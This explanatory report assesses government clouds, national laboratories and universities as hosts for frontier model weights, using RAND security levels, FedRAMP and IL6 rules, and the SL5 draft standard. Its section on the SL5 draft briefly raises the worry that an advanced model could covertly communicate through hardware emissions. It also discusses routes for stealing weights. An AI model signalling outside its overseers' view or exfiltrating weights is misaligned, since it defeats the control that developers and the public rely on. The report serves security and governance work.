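# Government Clouds, National Laboratories and Universities as Hosts for Frontier AI Model Weights

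## Depositing model weights with an outside host

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful output, and anyone with the finished file and enough computing hardware can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models. Customers send prompts to servers that the company controls and get answers back without receiving the file.

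Some safety research requires reading or changing what happens inside a model. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model's internal states mark a statement as false while its output presents the statement as true, or whether an unwanted behavior returns after a little retraining. One way to allow this research is a deposit, in which the developer places a copy of the weights with an outside organization, the host, which stores and runs the model and controls who may work on it. There is no public record of a developer making a full research deposit, so the evidence on how well one would work comes from similar cases, some of which are much more applicable than others.

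### The size of the file and the permanence of theft

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, one terabyte at one byte, and 500 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a nonprofit US research organization, assumed that frontier models are terabytes in size and will keep growing. It considered this an advantage for defenders, since a file that big is harder to move unnoticed.

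The large size of model weights offers limited protection against theft. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and copying it out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. At one megabyte per second, the same transfer takes more than eleven days, so some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted hard caps on the output of any machine with access to weights. Others thought such caps would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

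Nobody can undo a theft of model weights, because the thief can make further copies that the owner cannot recall. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The news reports it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Misuse is also cheap compared with training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring, which runs on the developer's servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,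 Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them, so the loss can extend beyond the stolen model.

### From querying a model to holding a copy

Writers on outside testing usually sort access into three levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as sending inputs and examining outputs, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next token or some of the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer). It can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data. White-box access covers all activations and gradients (measures of how a change in each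 weight would change the result), plus fine-tuning toward any objective the tester chooses.

Sources disagree on whether white-box access includes the weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include full visibility into weights, architecture and training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access as possession of the weights, the data and the pipeline that produced them. A narrower definition, the ability to read or change a model's internal computations, is more useful for comparing hosts. Under this definition, a researcher can have white-box access without being able to copy the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that an API, the software interface through which outsiders send requests, can offer some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. However, they warn that testers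 with access to activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

Holding a copy of a model's weights goes further than having white-box access to them. Under a deposit, only the host needs a copy, and researchers would get white-box access through the host.

The main reason to deposit weights with an outside host is that developers have rarely offered the same tools from their own servers. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, outside access depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to black-box queries, and evaluators rarely if ever saw model internals. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A host has no launch date to meet, so it could give a research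 group months.

A deposit would also give researchers a fixed version of the model to test. Brundage and colleagues report complaints that commercial API providers update models in the middle of testing, which invalidates earlier results, and swap in weaker or compressed versions under heavy load without telling anyone. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication needs sustained access to the same model even after newer versions replace it. A developer could promise this access, but it would have to keep an old model running on hardware that it wants for the next one.

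Model weights are only part of the product that customers use, which also includes a system prompt, tools, and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A researcher could therefore study the weights closely and still misunderstand the deployed system. The weights also don't include the training data or documentation. Another difficulty is that a recipient cannot tell whether the sender altered something before sending it, which Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) call the edit problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Researchers at the host would want proof that the file matches the model the developer sells.

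The developer's main objection is loss of control. Bluemke and colleagues call this the copy problem, in which whoever receives a piece of information controls its use from then on and usually faces no technical barrier to sharing it. With an API, the developer can enforce rules and withdraw access if a harmful capability turns up. After a deposit, it must rely on its contract with the host and any technical controls the two have built.

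Depositing weights with an outside host gives attackers a second copy to target. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy undoes otherwise comprehensive security, because attackers will go for the weaker one. A host therefore has to be roughly as secure as the developer, or the deposit makes the model easier to steal. This requirement is hard to meet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both third-party access to models and the prevention of model theft as open problems, and notes that broad access may conflict with security.

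### Serving a model is different from hosting its weights

In all known deployments of closed frontier models in government clouds, the developer or the cloud vendor operates the model inside a region that the government has accredited, and agency staff send it prompts. The weights sit in that region's data centers, but the agencies have no access to them, so these deployments are not deposits. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the same limit for any enterprise that deploys someone else's model: after an incident, it can pull logs, prompts and records of the model's tool calls, but it has neither the weights nor the training data.

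Government serving still shows that a developer will let its weights be stored in an accredited region and that the model runs there. It provides much less evidence about research, because serving needs only a narrow interface that takes prompts and returns text, which the operator can watch closely.

Tight limits on access to model weights conflict with the needs of research. For a system that can stop criminal groups and insiders, RAND recommends, among other measures, that authorized users reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder. Any code that touches the weights should offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model's internal computations mean, constantly write new code and want to run it alongside the weights.

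The volume of activation data is also a problem. A thousand tokens of text take up a few kilobytes. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte activations per token in each layer, the activations for that text take up 1,000 × 100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or two gigabytes. Under an output cap of one megabyte a second, exporting this one small sample would take more than half an hour. The host can avoid this delay by keeping the analysis on its own systems and releasing only the results, but then it has to supply the computing power, and someone has to check the results before they are released.

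RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public API service, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model independently. A deposit combines the research and on-premises settings. OpenAI's installation of a model at Los Alamos National Laboratory is probably the closest public example of such a deposit.

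### RAND's attacker capacities and Security Levels

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies for its 2024 report. It sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation, and listed 38 ways to get at weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. A system at each Security Level, SL1 to SL5, would probably stop attackers of the capacity with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both sets of definitions.

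| Security Level | Attacker capacity | Rough ceiling on one operation | Example attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | A well-known criminal hacking group |
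| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, $10 million, plus state resources | A leading state-sponsored hacking group |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus expertise years ahead of public knowledge | One of the most capable states, pursuing a top priority |

The distinction in this table that matters most for a deposit is between SL2 and SL3. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, but a deposit adds them, since the host brings its own administrators and admits visiting researchers. SL3 therefore looks like the minimum for any host. Some of RAND's experts went further and held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them drops to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. RAND suggests that tighter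 interfaces ease the trade-off between security and access. For a research host, this means letting many people run experiments while giving very few direct access to the weight file.

The levels rest on expert judgment, which is less certain at the higher levels. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, and others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's wording is accordingly more cautious for SL5: an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations at its level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, and the later SL5 Standard aims to make it achievable. RAND also describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so no host can be certified at SL3 the way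 a cloud region can be authorized by a government.

RAND's scale should be applied to hosts with caution, because RAND wrote its measures for AI companies, which control their own staff, buildings and networks. In a deposit, a cloud vendor, a laboratory contractor and a visiting research group may share that control, and RAND says that heavy investment against one kind of attack does nothing to close a gap elsewhere. The budgets in the table also date from 2024. AI tools that write and test code have probably lowered the price of an attack since then, so $10,000 may now buy something closer to what RAND meant by OC3.

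### Five kinds of host

The United States has five plausible kinds of host, two of which belong to commercial cloud vendors. A Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) High region is a part of a vendor's cloud that meets the government's most demanding standard set of controls for unclassified data. A classified region is a separate set of the vendor's data centers for Secret or Top Secret data, with no connection to the public internet. The defense department labels cloud services that handle data up to Secret as Impact Level 6. Both kinds of region operate under an authorization, an official's formal decision to accept the risk of using a system for a stated class of data.

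The national laboratories have two kinds of supercomputer. A classified laboratory machine is on a closed network and open only to people with the right security clearance. An open-science laboratory machine is for unclassified research, and outside scientists can apply for time on it. The fifth kind of host is a university center, a campus research computing facility. It may contain a research enclave, a section with stricter controls for sensitive material such as medical records.

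The same four criteria apply to all five. Security covers which of the attackers RAND describes the host would probably stop, and how much its authorization proves about that. Research use covers who could get access and whether they could run interpretability tools or retrain the model. Cost includes hardware, staff and any accreditation the host still lacks. Dependence covers who could halt the work, such as a cloud vendor that changes its terms or a developer that wants its weights back.

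The last question is whether these hosts would be neutral. The US government owns or accredits most of them, and it may have its own plans for a powerful model. Bluemke and colleagues call the general form of this worry the recursive oversight problem, in which appointing a third party to watch over sensitive information creates one more party that could misuse it.

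## What FedRAMP High, Impact Level 6 and Top Secret authorizations certify

Cloud vendors market their government regions by the approvals each region holds, and two of these approvals have misleading names. FedRAMP High covers only unclassified data, and "High" refers to the harm that a breach of that data would cause. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers classified information up to Secret. No Impact Level exists for Top Secret data, and the intelligence agencies have their own rules for clouds that hold it.

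The government wrote these rules to protect its own information in the cloud. A company's model weights don't fit neatly into any of the categories, so an authorization is only indirect evidence that a cloud region would suit a deposit.

### The rules at each level

A control is a single security requirement, such as logging what administrators do or screening staff before they get access. US government standards take their controls from a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its fifth revision (Rev5). FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* counts 410 controls for High, 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low. NIST made a small update to the catalog in August 2025, and FedRAMP plans to include it in its own lists, so the details may still change.

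The defense department uses a separate scale of four impact levels (ILs), defined in the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). IL2 is for public and other low-sensitivity data. IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which a law or government policy requires agencies to safeguard. IL5 is for the more sensitive of that information and for unclassified data from national security systems. IL6 is the only level for classified data.

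IL5 and IL6 both start from the FedRAMP High controls and add the defense department's own, plus "overlays", which are extra sets of controls for particular kinds of data. One overlay covers all classified information. The total at IL6 is therefore above 410 and varies with the kind of data.

DISA's guide excludes everything above Secret and refers readers to the intelligence community's clouds. Intelligence Community Directive 503 governs those clouds, and intelligence agency officials accept the risk under it. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) lists the directive among Microsoft's approvals. Outsiders can check much less about a Top Secret region than about the other levels.

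| Level | Data covered | Controls | Who assesses a vendor's region | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Unclassified data whose loss would do severe harm | 410 | An accredited outside assessor | FedRAMP certifies the service; each agency authorizes its own use |
| IL5 | Sensitive unclassified data, including data from national security systems | The High set plus defense additions | An accredited outside assessor, then DISA's reviewers | DISA's authorizing official, then the customer's |
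| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | The High set plus defense additions and controls for classified data | An accredited outside assessor, then DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | DISA's authorizing official, then the customer's |
| Top Secret | Classified data up to Top Secret | Chosen under Directive 503 | The intelligence agencies | An intelligence agency's authorizing official |

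### Changes since 2025

FedRAMP now calls its approval a certification instead of an authorization. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people inside and outside government believed that a "FedRAMP authorization" accepted a service's risk on behalf of every agency, which it never did. Each agency that uses the service still has to sign its own authorization to operate. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) lists the new labels. Classes B, C and D replace Low, Moderate and High, though most people still say "FedRAMP High" for Class D. Class A is a temporary step for vendors working toward a higher class.

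FedRAMP is replacing Rev5, its process for qualifying vendors, with one called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and machine-readable records. Vendors usually need a federal agency to sponsor them under Rev5. The assessment firm Schellman explains that 20x removes this requirement and that FedRAMP certifies the service directly.

The new 20x process does not yet reach the High level. The AI company Perplexity received the first full 20x certification, at Class C, in November 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) describes that class as the closest to the old Moderate level. FedRAMP (2026) published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot on October 15, and the news site FedScoop reports that the pilot should start by the end of March 2027.

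A vendor that wants High status today must therefore use Rev5, which closes to new applicants on June 11, 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications last until at least the end of 2028, so a deposit meant to last several years could outlast its host's current certification. FedRAMP expects the 20x version of Class D to give more assurance than the Rev5 version, but expects few commercial services to pay for it.

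The 2026 rules also give vendors more discretion. FedRAMP has removed most of the specific values it used to set in the controls and expects vendors to choose their own. It no longer assumes that all government customer data is sensitive, so it expects government-validated encryption only for data that is. Vendors now keep a list of the weaknesses they have accepted instead of filing plans to fix known weaknesses. These rules took effect on July 4, 2026, and enforcement begins on January 1, 2027. Two services in the same class may now differ more, so a developer would learn more from a vendor's list of accepted weaknesses than from the service's class.

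The defense department tightened its rules in the same period. Under the January 2025 guide, existing IL5 and IL6 services had until the end of that year to meet the Rev5 requirements and were told to plan a move to the High baseline. GovWin's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors* describes a later memo that has the National Security Agency help evaluate commercial clouds, and another, dated July 18, 2025, on stronger security protocols across the department. The January guide predates 20x, so it does not cover how a 20x Class D certification would count toward IL5 or IL6.

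Vendors at every level must maintain their authorization after the first approval. FedRAMP calls this ongoing certification, and a vendor that neglects it loses its status. DISA requires continuous monitoring and a yearly assessment. Its authorizing official can revoke an approval, although DISA describes this as an extreme measure. A vendor that may change owners must give six months' notice so that DISA can review the approval and customers have time to move their data out.

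### How a cloud, and then a model, becomes authorized

For a new IL6 region in a vendor's own data centers, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A part of the defense department sponsors the service, and the vendor wins a government contract that involves classified work. The vendor cannot get its buildings cleared without such a contract, and it cannot get IL6 approval without cleared buildings.
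2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency clears the facility, and the vendor's staff go through background investigations.
3. An accredited outside assessor tests the service against the FedRAMP High controls and the defense additions.
4. DISA and the counterintelligence agency check the assessor's report. DISA's staff then write an overall judgment of the risk, and its authorizing official decides whether to sign a provisional authorization.
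5. The government customer, which DISA calls the mission owner, sets up its own system on the cloud. Its authorizing official reviews the remaining risk and signs an authorization to operate.

FedRAMP High alone takes fewer steps. Under Rev5, an outside assessor tests the service, and the sponsoring agency and FedRAMP review the results. The vendor's buildings and staff don't need security clearances.

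A model normally reaches customers as a service that runs on a cloud. DISA requires such a service to get its own authorization even if the cloud already has one. The service gets credit for the controls the cloud meets, so the assessor can concentrate on the rest. Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, received its own IL6 authorization in April 2025, according to Microsoft (2025).

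These approvals apply to the service, and a provider can apparently add a new model to it without getting a new approval. OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to federal agencies in August 2026 under a FedRAMP approval that ChatGPT Enterprise already held, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). A listed approval therefore doesn't mean that anyone examined how a particular model's weights are stored.

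A research deposit would also depend on parts of the system that the vendor's authorization doesn't cover. If the host rents computing infrastructure, DISA's authorization covers the network, the storage, the physical machines and the software that divides them into virtual machines. The host is responsible for everything it installs on those virtual machines, which in a deposit would include the operating system, the researchers' accounts, their interpretability code and any checks on what leaves. RAND wanted as little outside code as possible near the weights, and nearly all the outside code in a deposit would be in the part the host is responsible for.

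The customer's authorizing official would have to accept the risk of visitors running new code next to a valuable file, and could reasonably refuse even in a region with every available approval.

DISA allows vendors to provide IL6 clouds only under contract to a federal department or agency, and the customers are agencies and their contractors. A developer or university could therefore use one for its own project only if a federal agency adopted the project as its mission, and that agency would then have the customer's rights over the data.

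### What changes inside a classified region

DISA expects an IL6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the vendor's commercial cloud. Most of the differences are in the buildings, networks and staff.

An unclassified government region still has an internet connection, even at IL5, where most defense users connect over private links. IL5 requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government, but federal customers can share machines with only software separating them.

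At IL6, the whole infrastructure, including the systems the vendor uses to manage it, must be separate from the vendor's other clouds. The equipment must be in a facility approved for classified work, and users connect through the defense department's Secret network (SIPRNet) or another approved circuit. Federal customers can still be separated from each other by software alone, so deposited weights could share hardware with other agencies' projects unless the contract required dedicated machines.

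The staffing rules also get stricter at higher impact levels. At IL4 and IL5, vendor staff with access to the systems or the data must be US citizens, nationals or other "US persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. At IL6 they must be citizens and have at least a Secret clearance, and people whose work could affect the whole government need a deeper background investigation. Even cleaners who enter the server rooms need a background check or an escort. These rules reduce the number of people who could steal a deposit, but they would also keep out many of the developer's own engineers, who might be the only people able to fix a fault in the model.

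A file usually enters a classified region on inspected storage media or through a cross-domain solution, a link between networks of different classification that checks each file against set rules. The main concern is malicious code in incoming files and classified information in outgoing ones, which usually face stricter checks. Model weights are hard to check in either direction because the file is huge and no reviewer can read it.

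Software updates have to take the same route. A programmer can install a new code library on an ordinary research machine in a minute, but in a classified region, the library and every later correction to it must first be inspected and transferred in. New models are similarly delayed.

### Models in government clouds

Microsoft offers OpenAI's models at every level. By April 2025, its Azure AI products were approved for FedRAMP High, IL2 through IL6 and Top Secret, according to Washington Technology. GPT-4 was available in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud by May 2024, and DefenseScoop later reported that Microsoft had added GPT-4o. On January 15, 2026, Microsoft added GPT-5.2 to its Secret and Top Secret clouds, as it announced in *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026). The three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, became available in its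 unclassified government cloud in September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is approved at IL4 and IL5 for its GovCloud regions and at IL6 for its Secret Region. These approvals show where a model sold through AWS could run, but not which models run there.

Anthropic's Claude models have also handled classified defense work, although the Defense Department has been replacing them. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete and mentioned early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Someone has therefore been adapting closed models for the government. This work is closer to research than serving a model is, but it doesn't show that the government holds the weights.

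Google has a provisional authorization at IL5, but Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* makes it conditional on customers using Assured Workloads, Google's product for applying compliance restrictions. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the defense department's AI portal, on August 31, 2026. A model's presence on the portal does not by itself show its Impact Level or whose data center holds its weights.

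OpenAI's models have the best-documented record at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

### Getting a deposit back

A developer that deposits weights in an unclassified region and keeps control of the account can download them when the project ends. Retrieving them from a classified region is much harder, because security staff normally treat any file placed on a classified system as classified at that system's level until someone reviews it and approves its release. They do this even if the file was already public, because classified information may have been added to it on the system without any obvious sign.

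A reviewer can check a memo by reading it line by line, but can't check a terabyte of numbers that way. Before the deposit, the developer can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents that practically no other file would share. If the copy on the classified system still has the same hash, nobody has added anything to it. The official in charge of release might accept a matching hash as evidence, but I know of no rule that requires them to.

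No such test exists for a retrained copy. If researchers trained the model on classified material, someone might be able to extract that material from the weights, so the retrained version would probably have to stay on the classified system.

The developer usually doesn't need the file returned, because it still has the original. It has more reason to want the host's copy destroyed, but its legal position is weak by default. DISA requires the vendor, at the mission owner's request, to hand over the mission owner's data in a standard format and to delete its own copies once the transfer has succeeded. A developer that is not the customer has no such claim on the vendor. DISA's default is also that the department owns the defense data that its users place or create in the cloud, so the developer would need a contract stating that the weights, and any versions retrained from them, remain its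 property.

The standard method of deletion is cryptographic erasure. The host stores the file only in encrypted form and later destroys the key, which leaves the data on the drives unreadable. DISA considers this a high-assurance method for stored data and requires it for backups too. The vendor must still sanitize or destroy the drives when they wear out.

Cryptographic erasure works only if nobody kept another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the file. A model normally has to be decrypted in memory to run, and researchers may have saved compressed or retrained versions elsewhere. DISA acknowledges in its guidance on data spills that cloud storage can create many changing copies whose physical location is difficult or impossible to determine. Vendors must also be able to isolate a government customer's data for investigators or give the investigators a forensic image of it. An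 image that included the weights would be one more copy, outside the vendor's control.

A developer could ask to witness the destruction of the encryption key and to receive the logs and a signed statement from the host. This would be good evidence that one known copy was gone, but it could not prove that no others existed. The same limit applies in an unclassified region, although there the developer could hold the key itself and cut off access from its own offices. On a closed network, it would need cleared staff on site or have to trust the host. A developer that could not tolerate the government keeping a copy of its model indefinitely should not deposit it in a classified region.

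## Whether an authorization shows that weights would withstand a state attacker

The argument for depositing weights in a government cloud begins with the data already stored there. If the Defense Department keeps military secrets in a region, the region should be safe enough for a company's model. This argument depends on four premises:

1. The controls that an authorization requires would stop a state attacker.
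2. The same controls protect the weights of a running model as well as they protect government records.
3. Someone competent has checked that the vendor really applies the controls.
4. The attacker can't get in through the vendor's own staff or its software updates.

If any of these is false, the region may still be secure, but its authorization is weak evidence of that.

Whether a region would withstand a state attacker also depends on the kind of operation. A region could hold up well against a leading state's routine espionage (SL4) and still lose a model to a top-priority operation (SL5).

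### What the SL5 Standard adds to the required controls

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that started work in March 2025, is writing a standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out 43 controls in ten families in the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They thank contributors including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though contributors may not endorse every part.

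The draft is useful here because it is an overlay on the NIST catalog, which FedRAMP and DISA also use. An overlay lists only what differs from existing rules, so the draft's 43 controls are not comparable with the 410 in FedRAMP High. This version also covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force plans to build the complete standard on top of IL6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for browsing the controls, already starts from IL6, with some different selections and some new controls.

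The specialists who set out to stop a top-priority state operation therefore consider the rules for Secret data a starting point and want additional controls. This is expert judgment, as no one has published a test in which an attacker got past IL6 controls but the SL5 additions would have stopped them. The task force plans to publish its detailed comparison of IL6 with SL5 in a later version.

The number of controls a system meets is a poor measure of their strength, because the catalog leaves many details to whoever applies it. Its control on exfiltration (the removal of data by an attacker) requires an organization to prevent exfiltration and to test its defenses at an interval it chooses. A vendor could plausibly meet this with monitoring software and an occasional test. The SL5 draft keeps the same control but adds hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave, even if an attacker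 has switched off the monitoring. Systems with and without this hardware would both comply with the control.

A classified region is ahead of the SL5 draft in some respects, because it already has cleared staff and a government-approved building. The SL5 draft sorts a company's staff into five sensitivity levels with increasingly strict vetting. It describes this as the closest a private company can come to government clearances, and says companies may still need the government's help. The draft also accepts commercial encryption devices for links between sites, while noting that government contractors can get NSA-certified ones that meet a higher standard. It allows a company's own chief security officer to certify its buildings, but lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance.

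In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, writes that no existing facility, including government facilities, and no existing security plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against top-priority operations by the most capable states. But a research deposit wouldn't need full use. It wouldn't have to serve millions of users or train new models from scratch, so a host could give up some uses in exchange for security.

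The premise about controls is therefore doubtful for top-priority operations and untested for routine ones. Nobody has publicly rated a FedRAMP High or IL6 region on RAND's scale.

### Protecting the weights of a running model

Government security rules mainly protect records, which the people entitled to them usually need to read. People can use a model without seeing the file that contains its weights, so a host can restrict that file much more tightly than an agency's email. The SL5 draft includes several measures of this kind that the authorizations lack.

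The draft's most important requirement is a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave the "weight enclave", a separate network inside one building that contains every system that touches the weights. The cap works even if an attacker controls every computer inside. The draft does not specify an exact rate because it depends on the size of the model. For a one-terabyte file, a cap of about 32 kilobytes per second would make a complete theft take a year, while still allowing roughly 8,000 tokens of text per second, enough for people to use the model normally. The method only works if the model is much larger than the output people need, which is true of text but often not of activations.

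On an ordinary server, an administrator or an attacker with the same privileges may be able to read decrypted weights in the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. The draft also requires accelerators that block such access even if the rest of the server is compromised. Current products don't fully meet this requirement. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, and commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a host could not reach SL5 today however much it spent.

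The draft also requires every program to be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs in the enclave, and it bans writing and running code there interactively. One reason is that an attacker could combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to smuggle out data. These restrictions would be a serious obstacle for researchers, although the draft lists interpretability among the activities that belong in an enclave.

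Finally, the draft requires shielded racks around the machines that hold the weights. Electronics give off faint radio signals that a nearby attacker can sometimes decode. The shielding has to weaken these signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power ten-billion-fold. The draft also raises the concern that an advanced model could deliberately use its hardware's emissions to communicate. Some classified buildings already have shielding, but the draft requires it around the racks as well as the room.

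The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reaches similar conclusions from a review of widely used standards, including the NIST catalog. It finds that these standards don't adequately cover who may access checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that developers save during training, or how to tell whether someone has altered them. Ordinary monitoring also has trouble with traffic between accelerators, because the volume is enormous and the traffic often passes no point where software could inspect it. A third gap involves the small controllers that let administrators manage servers remotely. An attacker who takes over the network connecting these controllers can spread across the whole cluster.

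The foundation studied data centers that train frontier models for a single owner, so its findings only partly apply to a deposit. A host that mostly runs a finished model would have less internal traffic to watch, but researchers who retrain the model would create checkpoints. The foundation says existing standards have worked well in the environments they were designed for, and it recommends adding AI-specific requirements to them. NIST is developing overlays for AI systems, which will cover model weights.

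A host can add protections that its authorization doesn't guarantee. A developer could insist on dedicated machines, a bandwidth cap and a rule that two people must approve any operation on the weight file, but it would have to write these terms into the contract.

### FedRAMP's review of GCC High

Good controls help only if the vendor applies them, and an outside developer mostly has to trust the government's reviewers to check that it does. The best-documented case of a check going wrong is FedRAMP's review of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's Office 365 suite for sensitive but unclassified government work. In March 2026, the news organization ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

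The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the product reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft said that producing these for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where in the data flow encryption took place. Members of the FedRAMP team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail.

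By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but still lacked the diagrams. Its interim director ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer took Microsoft's side.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team. The team set aside the argument about diagrams and examined other evidence, but reviewed only two of the suite's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

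FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, almost five years after the product first arrived. The main reason was that several agencies had already adopted it, as the rules allowed during the review, and a refusal would have affected all of them. The approval came with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft had hired and paid the outside assessors, as is normal under FedRAMP. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two of these firms, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that getting the necessary information from Microsoft was difficult or impossible. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet and says that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest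 for professional auditors.

Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation throughout, fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions of its approval. It blames FedRAMP for the delay, saying that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and vendors had to guess how much detail to include. This is a reasonable complaint about the process, but ProPublica reports that FedRAMP had sent Microsoft a template showing the level of detail it expected.

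The review shows that a service can hold a FedRAMP High approval without anyone at FedRAMP having confirmed how it protects its data. It doesn't show that GCC High was insecure, because the reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether it was secure. A developer considering a FedRAMP High region should ask for the data flow diagrams and the assessor's findings, and be wary of a vendor that can't produce them.

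FedRAMP may have less capacity for such checks now. ProPublica reports that the program has about two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The General Services Administration says FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. If the agency sponsoring a deposit lacks the staff for a thorough review, the developer may have to do most of the checking itself.

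### Digital escorts and the vendor's staff

The Defense Department adds its own review at the higher levels, but it apparently missed that engineers in China were helping to maintain Microsoft's government cloud. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that they had helped maintain the department's IL4 and IL5 systems for nearly a decade. The department's rules allow only US persons to access this data, so Microsoft had US workers with security clearances, known as digital escorts, enter the commands for the foreign engineers.

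When an engineer in China took on a support request, an escort in the United States picked it up and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of such exchanges with China-based staff each month. The contractor's job advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred.

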